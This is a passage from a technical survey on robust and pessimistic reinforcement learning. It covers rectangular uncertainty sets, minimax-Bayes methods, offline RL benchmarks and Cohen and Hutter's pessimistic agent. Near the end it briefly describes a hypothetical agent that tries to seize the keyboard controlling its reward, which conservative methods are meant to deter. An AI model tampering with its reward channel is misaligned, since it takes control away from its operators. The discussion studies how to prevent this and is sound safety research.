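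With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy picks each action half the time and guarantees a return of about 2.37. A policy that picks its first action at random, then repeats or switches depending on where it ended up, guarantees about 4.29. If the set also includes the averaged models, then in one of them each action leads to the good state half the time. Every policy returns about 2.37 in that model, so no policy can guarantee more over the larger set.

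### Robust Markov decision processes

Most work on planning against the worst model uses sets of models in which the worst case can be built piece by piece. Researchers who study these robust Markov decision processes call such a set rectangular, the term Epstein and Schneider used for sets of priors closed under recombination. A set is s-rectangular if the transition probabilities out of each state can be chosen independently of those out of every other state, and sa-rectangular if they can be chosen independently for each state-action pair.

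If the first and second steps of the two-step example count as separate states, an s-rectangular set that contains both models must also contain the environments that follow model 1 at one step and model 2 at the other. The agent in effect faces an adversary that may switch models between steps. What the agent learns at the first step doesn't help at the second, so it can treat each step separately. The safe arm guarantees 0.6 per step, while a coin flip to choose between A and B guarantees only 0.5, so the agent should choose the safe arm twice, for a total of 1.2.

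Here, playing safe also maximises expected return under a prior in which a fair coin picks the model anew at each step. The reduction holds for both kinds of adversary, but the supporting beliefs and the policies differ.

An sa-rectangular set gives the adversary more power by letting it, in effect, choose the model after seeing the agent's action. This makes no difference when the safe arm is worth 0.6, but it does when the safe arm is worth only 0.4.

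| The adversary chooses | Guarantee, safe arm pays 0.6 | Guarantee, safe arm pays 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one model for both steps | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a model at each step, before the action | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| a model at each step, after the action | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, with the safe arm at 0.4, the agent should toss a new coin at each step to choose between A and B. In the last row, tossing a coin doesn't help, for the same reason that Raiffa's coin had no value in the row calculation.

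The reward for accepting a rectangular set is dynamic programming, which means solving a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. The highest guaranteed return from each state, $v(s)$, satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P}\ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ ranges over the set. A computer can start from any guess at $v$ and apply the right side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ about 44 passes remove 99 per cent of it.

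Grand-Clément gives the main duality theorem. If an s-rectangular set is also convex and compact, some stationary policy is optimal even among history-dependent ones, and

$$\max_\pi \min_P R(\pi, P) = \min_P \max_\pi R(\pi, P)$$

Here the minimum is over single sets of transition probabilities, not over weightings of them. The usual minimax theorem does not give this result directly, because return is not linear in $P$. The proof instead applies the theorem to the one-step calculation at each state, which is linear in both $\pi$ and $P$. Because the set is rectangular, the worst cases at the separate states together form one member of the set.

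This is a stronger reduction than the one for ensembles. A robust policy is optimal in a single Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, so an agent that follows it has no use for evidence about the model. Robust policies may still have to randomise. In one example with two states and two actions, the only optimal stationary policy picks the first action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 0.73. Some deterministic policy does equally well in the worst-case model for that policy but has a lower minimum value over the whole set, which is the familiar problem with replacing the maxmin rule by a prior. For sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is always optimal, even if the set is not convex.

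Rectangularity makes the agent too pessimistic when the environment does not switch between models. In the two-step example, the rectangular agent gets 1.2 in both models when it could have had 1.5 in both. Assuming that the model is fixed when it can switch is a worse mistake in this example, because an agent that tries A or B at random and then relies on what it has learned may get 0.5 from the first step and nothing from the second.

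An engineer who suspects that conditions drift, or that an opponent is adapting, therefore has a reason to use a rectangular set. One who faces a fixed but unknown environment may still choose a rectangular set because it makes computation easier, and the guarantee remains valid. If a set estimated from data contains the true transition probabilities with probability 95 per cent, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return with at least that probability. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular cannot lower the probability that it contains the true values.

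### Sets that are not rectangular

When the same unknown quantity affects several states, a rectangular set ignores the resulting dependence between them. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), non-rectangular sets capture this dependence much better but lack the step-by-step equation that makes rectangular problems manageable.

Grand-Clément shows why the equation fails with an example in which an unknown probability $p$ affects the payoffs in two states. A high $p$ is bad in the first state and good in the second. An agent that knows it will start in the second state should always take an action there that gives a payoff of 0 for sure. An agent equally likely to start in either state should take that action only half the time, because the risky action in the second state hedges against a high $p$ in the first. The best choice in a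 state therefore depends on which other state the agent might have started in, so no policy is best for every starting distribution. An agent that plans afresh on learning its state will stop hedging, as the maxmin agents in the coin example did when they updated every prior.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that only rectangular sets allow dynamic programming for every choice of rewards. In the 2026 notes' version for optimal policies, the robust equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular.

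There are exceptions if the rewards do not depend on the next state. The best known are r-rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities for every state and action are fixed mixtures of a few shared distributions that can vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proved duality for these sets and showed that the robust policy is optimal in the adversary's worst-case model. It contrasted them sharply with s-rectangular sets, for which sometimes only randomised policies are robustly optimal. The contrast now looks smaller, since Grand-Clément's theorem shows that s-rectangular sets also have an equilibrium, in which the randomised policy is one of several that tie for best in the adversary's model.

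Grand-Clément and colleagues also found that when a non-rectangular set allows dynamic programming under this restriction on rewards, some rectangular set gives each policy the same worst-case return as the original set does. This undercuts much of the reason for using r-rectangular sets, which modellers introduced to be less pessimistic than rectangular ones.

Without any such structure, even computing a policy's worst-case return can be hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of deciding whether a network has a tour that visits every point once. The only reward is at the starting point, and the adversary chooses transition probabilities that keep the agent away from it for as long as possible. The worst-case return reaches a certain lower limit exactly when such a tour exists, so a fast general method for computing worst-case returns would also solve the tour problem, which is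 widely believed to have no fast solution.

The 2025 paper on dual formulations studies how to evaluate policies when transition probabilities are uncertain and the set of possible transitions is non-rectangular, a problem it describes as previously unresolved. It considers sets that contain all transition probabilities within a given distance of an estimate, and builds on the exact formulas available for rectangular sets.

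A finite ensemble avoids this difficulty. A computer can find a policy's floor by evaluating the policy in each model and taking the lowest result. Duality also holds without rectangularity if the adversary can choose weights on whole models and the agent can use its history. It fails if the adversary must choose a single model. In the two-step example, an agent that knows the model gets 2 in either case, so the lowest optimal return is 2, but the best guarantee without that knowledge is 1.5. In Grand-Clément's repeating example, the figures are about 4.74 and 4.29. The gap closes in both examples when the adversary puts equal weights on the models.

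Finding the policy remains hard. Grand-Clément notes that maximising expected return is intractable in general when the model is drawn once and then stays fixed, even with two models and known weights. The agent must plan for what it will have learned by each later step, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning

The idea of computing the least favourable weights for a learning agent goes back at least to *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014), which proposed worst-case priors to address the problem of specifying prior beliefs. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues developed the idea in 2023. They proved the minimax theorem for finite sets of models, then tested whether worst-case priors can be computed in practice and whether the resulting policies are more robust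 than those based on a uniform prior. They mostly measured regret against an agent that knows the true model.

Their first algorithm, gradient descent-ascent, samples models from the current prior and changes the policy slightly to lower its regret on them, then changes the prior slightly to raise the new policy's regret, and repeats. With finitely many models and a separate set of action probabilities for every history, the method provably approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. It has no such guarantee for the infinite families of models or the more compact policies that large problems require.

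The second algorithm, a cutting-plane method, needs a finite set of models and a planner that can find the optimal policy for any weights on them. In the two-step example, suppose the first guess gives model 1 a weight of 0.7. The optimal policy then tries A first and has a regret of 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. Moving weight towards model 2 raises this policy's expected regret, so the least favourable weight on model 1 can't be above 0.7, and the algorithm discards all weights above that.

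It then picks a new guess near the centre of the remaining region. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume, so 20 cuts leave at most about 0.03 per cent of the original volume. In the example, the guesses converge to one half, where trying A first and trying B first tie, and the minimax policy mixes the two. If the planner's policies are only within $\epsilon$ of optimal, the lowest achievable regret under the resulting prior is within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum.

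Kleine Buening and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. The first used bandit problems, which have a single state and several arms, each giving a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. They gave each arm an independent Beta prior, for which an exact Bayes-optimal policy is known, and searched for the prior under which that policy has the highest regret. With two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, this worst-case prior was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm, which is close to uniform but puts slightly more probability on arms that almost always or almost never give a reward. Regret was typically high when the two arms had similar priors. The worst-case prior became more concentrated as the number of arms or the discount factor increased.

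The second set used randomly generated models with a horizon of five steps, short enough to compute optimal policies exactly. With two models, the minimax policy had the same regret whatever the weights, while each of the deterministic policies it mixed did worse on one side of the least favourable weighting. Across five collections of 16 models, the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for uniform weights.

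The third set was closer to a realistic learning problem, with five states, two actions, a horizon of 1,000 steps and infinitely many possible models. The priors were products of Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for unknown transition probabilities. An average of two such priors is generally not in the family, so the set of priors isn't convex, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the minimax equation holds for it. They used gradient descent-ascent to find an approximate minimax policy, then tested it on six priors against the best responses they had computed to the uniform prior and the worst-case prior. The minimax policy was the most robust over the six priors as a whole. This is encouraging, but six priors are a small sample, and neither the policy nor the worst-case prior was guaranteed to be optimal.

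Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, also train a history-dependent policy over an ensemble, but they weight every learned model equally instead of searching for the worst weights. They use equal weights to approximate the Bayesian posterior, and maximise the average return. This removes the outer search and lets them handle much larger problems.

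Equal weights are least favourable in the two-step example only because the example is symmetric. Suppose the ensemble has three members, two of which match model 1. An agent that weights all three equally gives model 1 a total weight of 2/3, so it always tries A first and gets only 1 if model 2 is right. The maxmin policy still tosses a fair coin and guarantees 1.5, because a duplicate model doesn't change any policy's worst case. Duplicates have no effect on the maxmin policy even when agreement between members is good evidence that they are right.

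## Pessimistic and Bayesian reinforcement learning compared

An agent that can experiment while it learns can find out which of its models is right. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot experiment and must produce a policy from a fixed dataset. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as examples. In both, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately and can be harmed by experiments.

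The dataset may contain little or nothing about some actions, so many models of the environment fit it equally well. A pessimistic learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case return over the plausible models, or penalises actions about which its models disagree. A Bayesian learner maximises its weighted average return over the plausible models. By the reduction for ensembles, an ideal pessimistic learner is also a Bayesian learner that puts the least favourable weights on the models, so the two should differ only in their weights. Practical versions differ in other ways, which makes it harder to tell how their test scores relate to ambiguity.

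### What pessimism guarantees

Jiang and Xie explain the advantage of pessimism with a three-armed bandit. For a numerical example, suppose the dataset leads to these estimates of each arm's average reward.

| Arm | Estimate | Plausible range | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.7 |

A learner that trusts the estimates picks arm 2, which looks good only because its few recorded pulls happened to yield rewards, and gets 0.2. A pessimistic learner picks the arm whose range has the highest lower end, which is arm 3, and gets 0.7.

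Arm 1 would have been better still, but there is a limit to how much the pessimist can lose. Let $R(a)$ be the true average reward of arm $a$ and $R^-(a)$ the lower end of its range. Let $a^*$ be the best arm and $\hat a$ the pessimist's choice. If every true average lies within its range, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the chosen arm's reward is at least the lower end of its range, and the second because no arm's range has a higher lower end. The bound therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best arm. Here the bound is 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.1. The argument also works with any other arm in place of $a^*$, so the pessimist does almost as well as any arm whose reward is estimated precisely, even if the data on the other arms are poor.

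In longer problems, it matters whether the data cover the situations a policy leads to. Jiang and Xie measure this with a coefficient $C_\pi$. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often policy $\pi$ produces it by how often it appears in the data, and $C_\pi$ is the highest of these ratios. If half the data came from running $\pi$, the coefficient is at most 2. If $\pi$ ever produces a combination that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

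Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies and estimates their returns with a finite set $F$ of value functions, which predict the return that follows each state and action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\,\log(|F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for any comparison policy $\pi_c$ in $\Pi$. Here $J$ is the true return, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of recorded steps. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The result assumes that $F$ contains the true value function of every policy in $\Pi$, and that updating a member of $F$ by one step of $\pi_c$ gives another member.

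A learner that acts on its best estimates has a bound of the same form, but with the largest coefficient of any policy in $\Pi$ in place of $C_{\pi_c}$. Its data must cover every policy, including the bad ones, because any of them might look good by chance. Sometimes no dataset can do this. In a problem that Jiang and Xie consider, every sequence of actions leads to a different place, so with two actions and 20 steps, some policy has a coefficient of at least $2^{20}$, about a million, however the experimenter gathers the data.

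The same idea works with models in place of value functions. Let $M$ contain every model that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. The learner then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in M}\ J_m(\pi)$$

where $J_m(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ in model $m$. This is the maxmin rule again. If the true environment is in $M$, a policy's floor is a lower bound on its true return, and a similar guarantee follows.

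Exact solutions are usually too hard to compute. One more tractable algorithm alternates between finding the worst plausible value function for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions that have scored well so far. It outputs a mixture of the past policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run. As with the computed minimax-regret rules, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the individual policies in it.

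### Return, regret and a reference policy

As in Manski's treatment problem, a pessimist who cares about regret may choose differently from one who cares about return. Jiang and Xie show this with two arms, where arm 1 pays between 0.4 and 0.6 on average, arm 2 pays between 0.2 and 0.8, and every combination of these averages is possible.

| Choice | Lowest return | Highest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
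| arm 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| arm 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| fair coin between them | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A learner that maximises its lowest return picks arm 1. A learner that minimises its highest regret tosses the coin, which halves the regret of either arm. Each choice is best under some prior, but not under the same prior.

A third objective is to maximise the lowest advantage, across the plausible models, over a fixed reference policy such as the one that collected the data. The reference policy's advantage over itself is zero in every model, so the learner can always guarantee at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible models, the new policy is never worse than the reference policy. Jiang and Xie note that this guarantee can be valuable in industry.

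### Worst cases and uncertainty penalties

Two kinds of pessimism date from the early papers. In one, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated value of each action. The penalty has the same form as the bonus that learners able to experiment often add to encourage exploration, but with the opposite sign. It removes what Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, in which a poorly covered course of action looks good by chance, as arm 2 did. For environments with a certain linear structure, they proved that no method can improve on theirs by more than factors that depend on the dimension and the horizon.

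Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, instead took the worst case over all models that fit the data well. If the true model is in the class, their learner can compete with any policy that the data cover, including history-dependent policies.

The two approaches can disagree even about a single choice. Suppose a known arm pays 0.5, and two models predict that another arm pays 0.6 and 1. The other arm's worst case is 0.6, so the maxmin rule picks it. A penalised learner scores each arm by its average prediction minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the predictions. The other arm has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so with $\lambda = 2$ it scores only 0.4. The penalised learner therefore picks the known arm, although the other is better in both models.

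No weighting of the models supports that choice. For $N$ models with predictions $x_i$, average $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalised score can be written as

$$\bar x - \lambda s = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{x_i - \bar x}{s}\right)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, but some can be negative. With two models, $\lambda = 1$ puts all the weight on the model with the lower prediction, which is the maxmin rule. With $\lambda = 2$, that model has weight 1.5 and the other has weight −0.5, so raising the higher prediction lowers the arm's score. With 100 models, $\lambda$ must be at most about 0.1 to guarantee that no weight is negative.

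In longer problems, penalties are less closely connected to worst cases. Ni and colleagues relate them to a softer problem in which an adversary may choose any model but is penalized for moving away from a reference model. For one measure of distance, the adversary's effect amounts to subtracting a multiple of the variance of the next state's value, plus smaller terms. Practical algorithms use the disagreement within an ensemble in place of that variance.

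Some model-free learners are more extreme and ignore every action missing from the data. Ni and colleagues show that this is a true worst-case rule over a very large set of models. The learner acts as if any unrecorded action will earn the lowest possible reward forever, because some model in the set allows it.

### An arm that the data never show

Ni and colleagues illustrate the Bayesian case with a two-armed bandit. In their dataset, every run consists of 100 pulls of the same arm, which gives a reward half the time. They trained an ensemble on these data, and its members' predictions differed little for the recorded arm but about ten times as much for the other.

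With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent always picks the recorded arm, however much the unseen arm would pay. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm for a while and then settles on whichever arm seems better. In tests, it earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much more when it was better. Suppose the trial takes ten pulls. The Bayesian agent's expected total is 46 if the unseen arm pays 10 per cent of the time and 90 if it pays 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for the pessimistic agent in both cases.

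The pessimistic guarantee holds in this problem but is of little use, because it ensures only that the pessimist does as well as the one policy the data cover, which is always pulling the recorded arm. The reduction to expected utility also applies. If the unseen arm might never give a reward, the maxmin policy is to leave it alone, which is also the best policy for a Bayesian who is certain that the arm never gives one. An agent that follows this policy will not find out if the arm does give rewards, because it never pulls it. In this problem the pessimist and the Bayesian differ only in their weights, and the pessimist's weights are hard to defend as beliefs.

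Ni and colleagues also prove that Bayesian policies beat worst-case policies by a definite margin on some of these lopsided datasets. Averaging over the plausible models limits how much poor coverage can hurt the Bayesian policy, but the worst-case policy has no such limit.

Bayesian learners do not need data on every policy either. The learner that needed full coverage in Jiang and Xie's comparison used its best estimates instead of averaging over plausible models. Uehara and Sun give a Bayesian algorithm that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior (the prior after updating on the data) and improves the policy a little in that model. It learns a near-optimal policy from partial coverage without built-in pessimism. However, this guarantee holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, so it gives little assurance to someone who doubts the prior.

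### NEUBAY

NEUBAY, the algorithm Ni and colleagues built, trains 100 equally weighted models on the dataset and improves its history-dependent policy by running it inside them. Each simulated run, or rollout, uses a single model throughout, so the policy can learn during the run which model it is in. The rollout ends early if the models' predictions for the current state and action differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset.

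They tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots, using a scoring scale on which a random policy typically gets 0 and an expert 100. The first two benchmarks involve walking, running and hopping. In Adroit a robotic arm handles objects, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Pessimistic rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
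| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The rival in each row is the method with the highest average, except for Adroit and AntMaze, where it is the best method that also learns a model. The strongest pessimistic method was ahead on every benchmark, though only narrowly on the first.

NEUBAY beat the previous best average score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Five are locomotion datasets from D4RL, three with a two-legged walker and two with a one-legged hopper. The other two are Adroit tasks with a pen and a hammer. The largest gain was on the pen task, where the best average score rose from 74.1 to 91.3. On the walker's medium-quality data, it rose from 95.5 to 106.4.

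Coverage explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. For the hopper with medium-quality data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best pessimistic method scored 110.8.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on that task from 54.2 to 105.8, so the task clearly needed pessimism. Pessimism also helped on two other tasks, but each needed a penalty of a different size. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. However, a pessimistic method with a different design has the best AntMaze score in the table.

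Without memory, the average on those mazes fell from 43.2 to 1.3, but on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. The Bayesian argument relies on agents learning from experience, but this learning seems to have contributed little on NeoRL.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy can improve through later interaction. The scores may therefore understate the benefit of a Bayesian policy when conditions change or when it can practise over several attempts. Another weakness affects both Bayesian and pessimistic results, because researchers commonly tune settings by testing policies in the true environment, which a learner with only the dataset could not do. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset this way.

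### Weighting the models by their bad news

Another algorithm from 2026 comes close to treating pessimism as a choice of weights. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, start with a uniform prior over a pool of learned models and draw ten of them at each update. For each state and action, they keep the five models that predict the lowest value $q_i$ for what comes next, and weight them by

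$$\alpha_i \propto \exp(-q_i/\lambda)$$

These weights minimise the average predicted value plus a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for concentrating on a few models. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the model that predicts the lowest value. When $\lambda$ is very large, the five models receive almost equal weight.

The weights on the models vary with the action, so this is not an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a pessimistic prior. Suppose one model predicts that action A leads to a state worth 1 and action B to a state worth 0, and another model predicts the reverse. Under any fixed weights, the values of A and B add up to 1, so at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more, and a safe action worth 0.4 is never the best choice. If the learner instead keeps both models and uses Lin and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.33$, it evaluates each action with about 95 per cent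 of the weight on the model that predicts the worse state for that action. A and B are then each worth about 0.05, and the learner prefers the safe action.

The method therefore weights the models, but its weights do not amount to one prior over whole models. They correspond to the belief that whichever action the agent takes, the model that is bad for that action is probably right. Once the values have settled, averaging the models with these weights gives one set of transition probabilities, and the agent behaves optimally for that average, apart from some smoothing of the policy. The method resembles a robust Markov decision process in which the adversary moves after the agent, and it gives the agent no reason to learn which model is right.

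Lin and colleagues report that their method averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the best of nine rivals, and scored highest on 12 of the 18. On the 12 datasets that were also used to test NEUBAY, their method averaged 81.7 and NEUBAY averaged 80.1. The two methods weight the models in opposite ways but gave similar results. The comparison is rough because NEUBAY's settings were tuned to each dataset, while the other method's were fixed.

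Within the method, milder pessimism tended to score higher. On a running task with a mixture of medium and expert data, keeping the eight lowest of ten models scored 111.2, while keeping the lowest four scored 95.5. Lin and colleagues suggest that low-quality data call for more pessimism, the opposite of what NEUBAY's results suggest. Their evidence is slight, because on random data a smaller $\lambda$ raised one score by 3 per cent, left another almost unchanged and lowered the third by 5 per cent.

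### Overestimated values

Pessimism also corrects a calculation error that has little to do with ambiguity. Most of these algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, or updating the estimate for one state using their own estimate for the next. The policy then favours the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. In offline learning, the learner cannot correct them by trying the actions.

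Suppose the true values of ten actions come from a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds independent noise with the same spread. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 2.18, but the action with that estimate is worth only about 1.09 on average. A Bayesian who knows both distributions halves every estimate, which gives the correct average of 1.09. An exact Bayesian calculation therefore corrects the error without any aversion to ambiguity. Penalizing uncertain estimates is a cruder correction, which works because the least reliable estimates are often the most inflated.

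NEUBAY has no penalty and relies on long rollouts. If a rollout runs for $H$ steps before the learner falls back on its own estimate, Ni and colleagues bound the error in the starting value by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in that final estimate and the $\delta_j$ are the errors made in updating along the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, 95 per cent of the final error remains after 5 steps but only about 8 per cent after 256. The price is that the model's own mistakes accumulate, which is why rollouts stop where the models disagree too much.

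Most methods that learn a model use rollouts of 1 to 20 steps. In 21 of the 23 NEUBAY tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold so that rollouts ended sooner, the agent remained just as neutral towards ambiguity, but the D4RL locomotion average fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and scores dropped to nearly zero on 16 datasets. In these failures, the estimated values were far above what the policies achieved.

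Ni and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sims and colleagues, which found that short rollouts lead to severe overestimation even when the learner has the true dynamics. In that case the models all make the same predictions, so penalties based on disagreement vanish and the values become inflated. This is the clearest sign that overestimation is a separate problem from ambiguity.

Pessimistic methods can also use long rollouts. MOReL, a pessimistic algorithm from 2020, treats any state and action on which its models disagree too much as a dead end with a large penalty. It therefore never uses value estimates from those regions, and its rollouts can run for up to 500 steps. MOPO, from the same year, only lowers the rewards there and usually uses rollouts of 1 to 5 steps.

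In their position paper, Ni and colleagues describe overestimation as the main technical reason for pessimism, and safety as another reason in high-stakes uses. They argue that long rollouts weaken the case for pessimism as a default. But they accept that overestimation returns when a learner relaxes its pessimism, and that some pessimism may still be necessary.

### How far the reduction applies

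The reduction for ensembles requires policies that can randomise and use history, and a planner that finds the best of them. Many pessimistic algorithms train policies that depend only on the current state, and often run them without randomising. A deterministic pessimistic policy may therefore be one that no Bayesian with the same models would choose, such as playing safe twice in the two-step example.

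The algorithms also depart from their theory. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions of the mixture algorithm above update values backwards from the end of a run, so pessimism about its start can hardly affect the values of later steps. Penalties computed from a neural network's internal features also lack the guarantee they have in the linear case. Approximation affects Bayesian methods too. Cutting NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered its average D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 65.9.

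The reduction explains the unseen arm well, because there the pessimistic and Bayesian methods disagree only about how likely the arm is to give a reward. It explains much less of the benchmark scores. With everything else in NEUBAY unchanged, a moderate penalty raised the D4RL locomotion average only from 80.1 to 80.4, whereas shorter rollouts lowered it by more than 57 points. A penalty could still make a large difference on individual datasets, as it did for the hopper, but part of the hopper gain may have come from correcting inflated values.

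## Pessimism when every model may be wrong

Pessimistic learners have a guarantee only if the true environment is among the models they consider plausible, in which case learning theorists call the problem realizable. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps this assumption and uses the maxmin rule to prevent accidents that nobody can specify in advance. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which uses the rule to do without the assumption. In both cases, a critic can ask whether an ordinary Bayesian with the least favourable prior would do as well.

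### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation with unlimited computing power. It starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. It can also hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights of the models by Bayes' rule.
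2. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total weight passes a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over the models it has kept.
4. It either follows that policy or defers to the mentor.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2, the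 agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be any event that a computer can detect from the history within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's models must include the true environment $\mu$ and every other world-model that a computer can run within similar limits. One of these, $\mu_E$, matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.

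As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. While the agent keeps $\mu_E$, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore takes some other action or defers. It can drop $\mu_E$ only if the model's weight falls below $1-\beta$, so the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

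$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If this weight is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The designers can improve matters by letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, which raises the weight of the true environment.

The designers need a limit on how hard the catastrophe they fear is to detect, but they do not have to define it. The theorem covers only actions that bring $E$ about immediately, and it does not rule out the mentor causing $E$. Taking an action that will probably lead to a catastrophe later also counts as an event, but it may be too hard to detect for the theorem to apply. In an informal post with the same title, Cohen adds that the agent is not tractable and that, at a level of pessimism known to be safe, it might never become much better than a human.

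Cohen expects that a much lower level of pessimism would be enough to prevent some kinds of bad behaviour. Suppose the agent has one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that relied on the keyboard model alone might try to seize the keyboard. If it kept both models, its worst-case expected reward for seizing the keyboard would be low, because doing so would not satisfy the operators.

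### Why one prior may not fit the agent

The reduction for ensembles does not apply here, even though the agent solves a maxmin problem over finitely many models at each step, because Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies. In the two-step example with arms A and B, an agent limited to such policies would play safe twice, which is not optimal under any weighting of the models.

Even if the agent could randomise, it would still rebuild its set of models at every step, and the least favourable priors at different steps need not be the same prior updated on the evidence. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95, the agent cares only about its next reward, and the mentor plays no part.

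| Model | Weight at first | Weight after the evidence | Reward for a new action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.945 | 0.955 | 1 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| C | 0.010 | 0 | 1 |

At first the agent keeps A and B. The new action might pay 0, so the agent takes a familiar action that pays 0.4 in every model. A Bayesian would do this only if B had a probability of at least 0.6. The agent then observes an outcome that rules out C and was equally likely under A and B. The weight of A alone is now above 0.95, so the agent drops B. It takes the new action even if the familiar one now pays 0.5, which a Bayesian would do only if B had a probability of at most 0.5. But ruling out C cannot make B less probable, so no single prior fits both choices.

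The agent has stopped guarding against B without learning anything that favours A over B. In the theorem, $\beta$ is high enough to make this unlikely for $\mu_E$.

The reduction does not make the theorem redundant either, because a model with a weight of one in a million can stop the pessimistic agent from causing $E$. A Bayesian with the same beliefs would almost ignore that model. The Bayesian might have to give most of its belief to $\mu_E$ to be as cautious, and designers who could identify that model could have forbidden $E$ instead.

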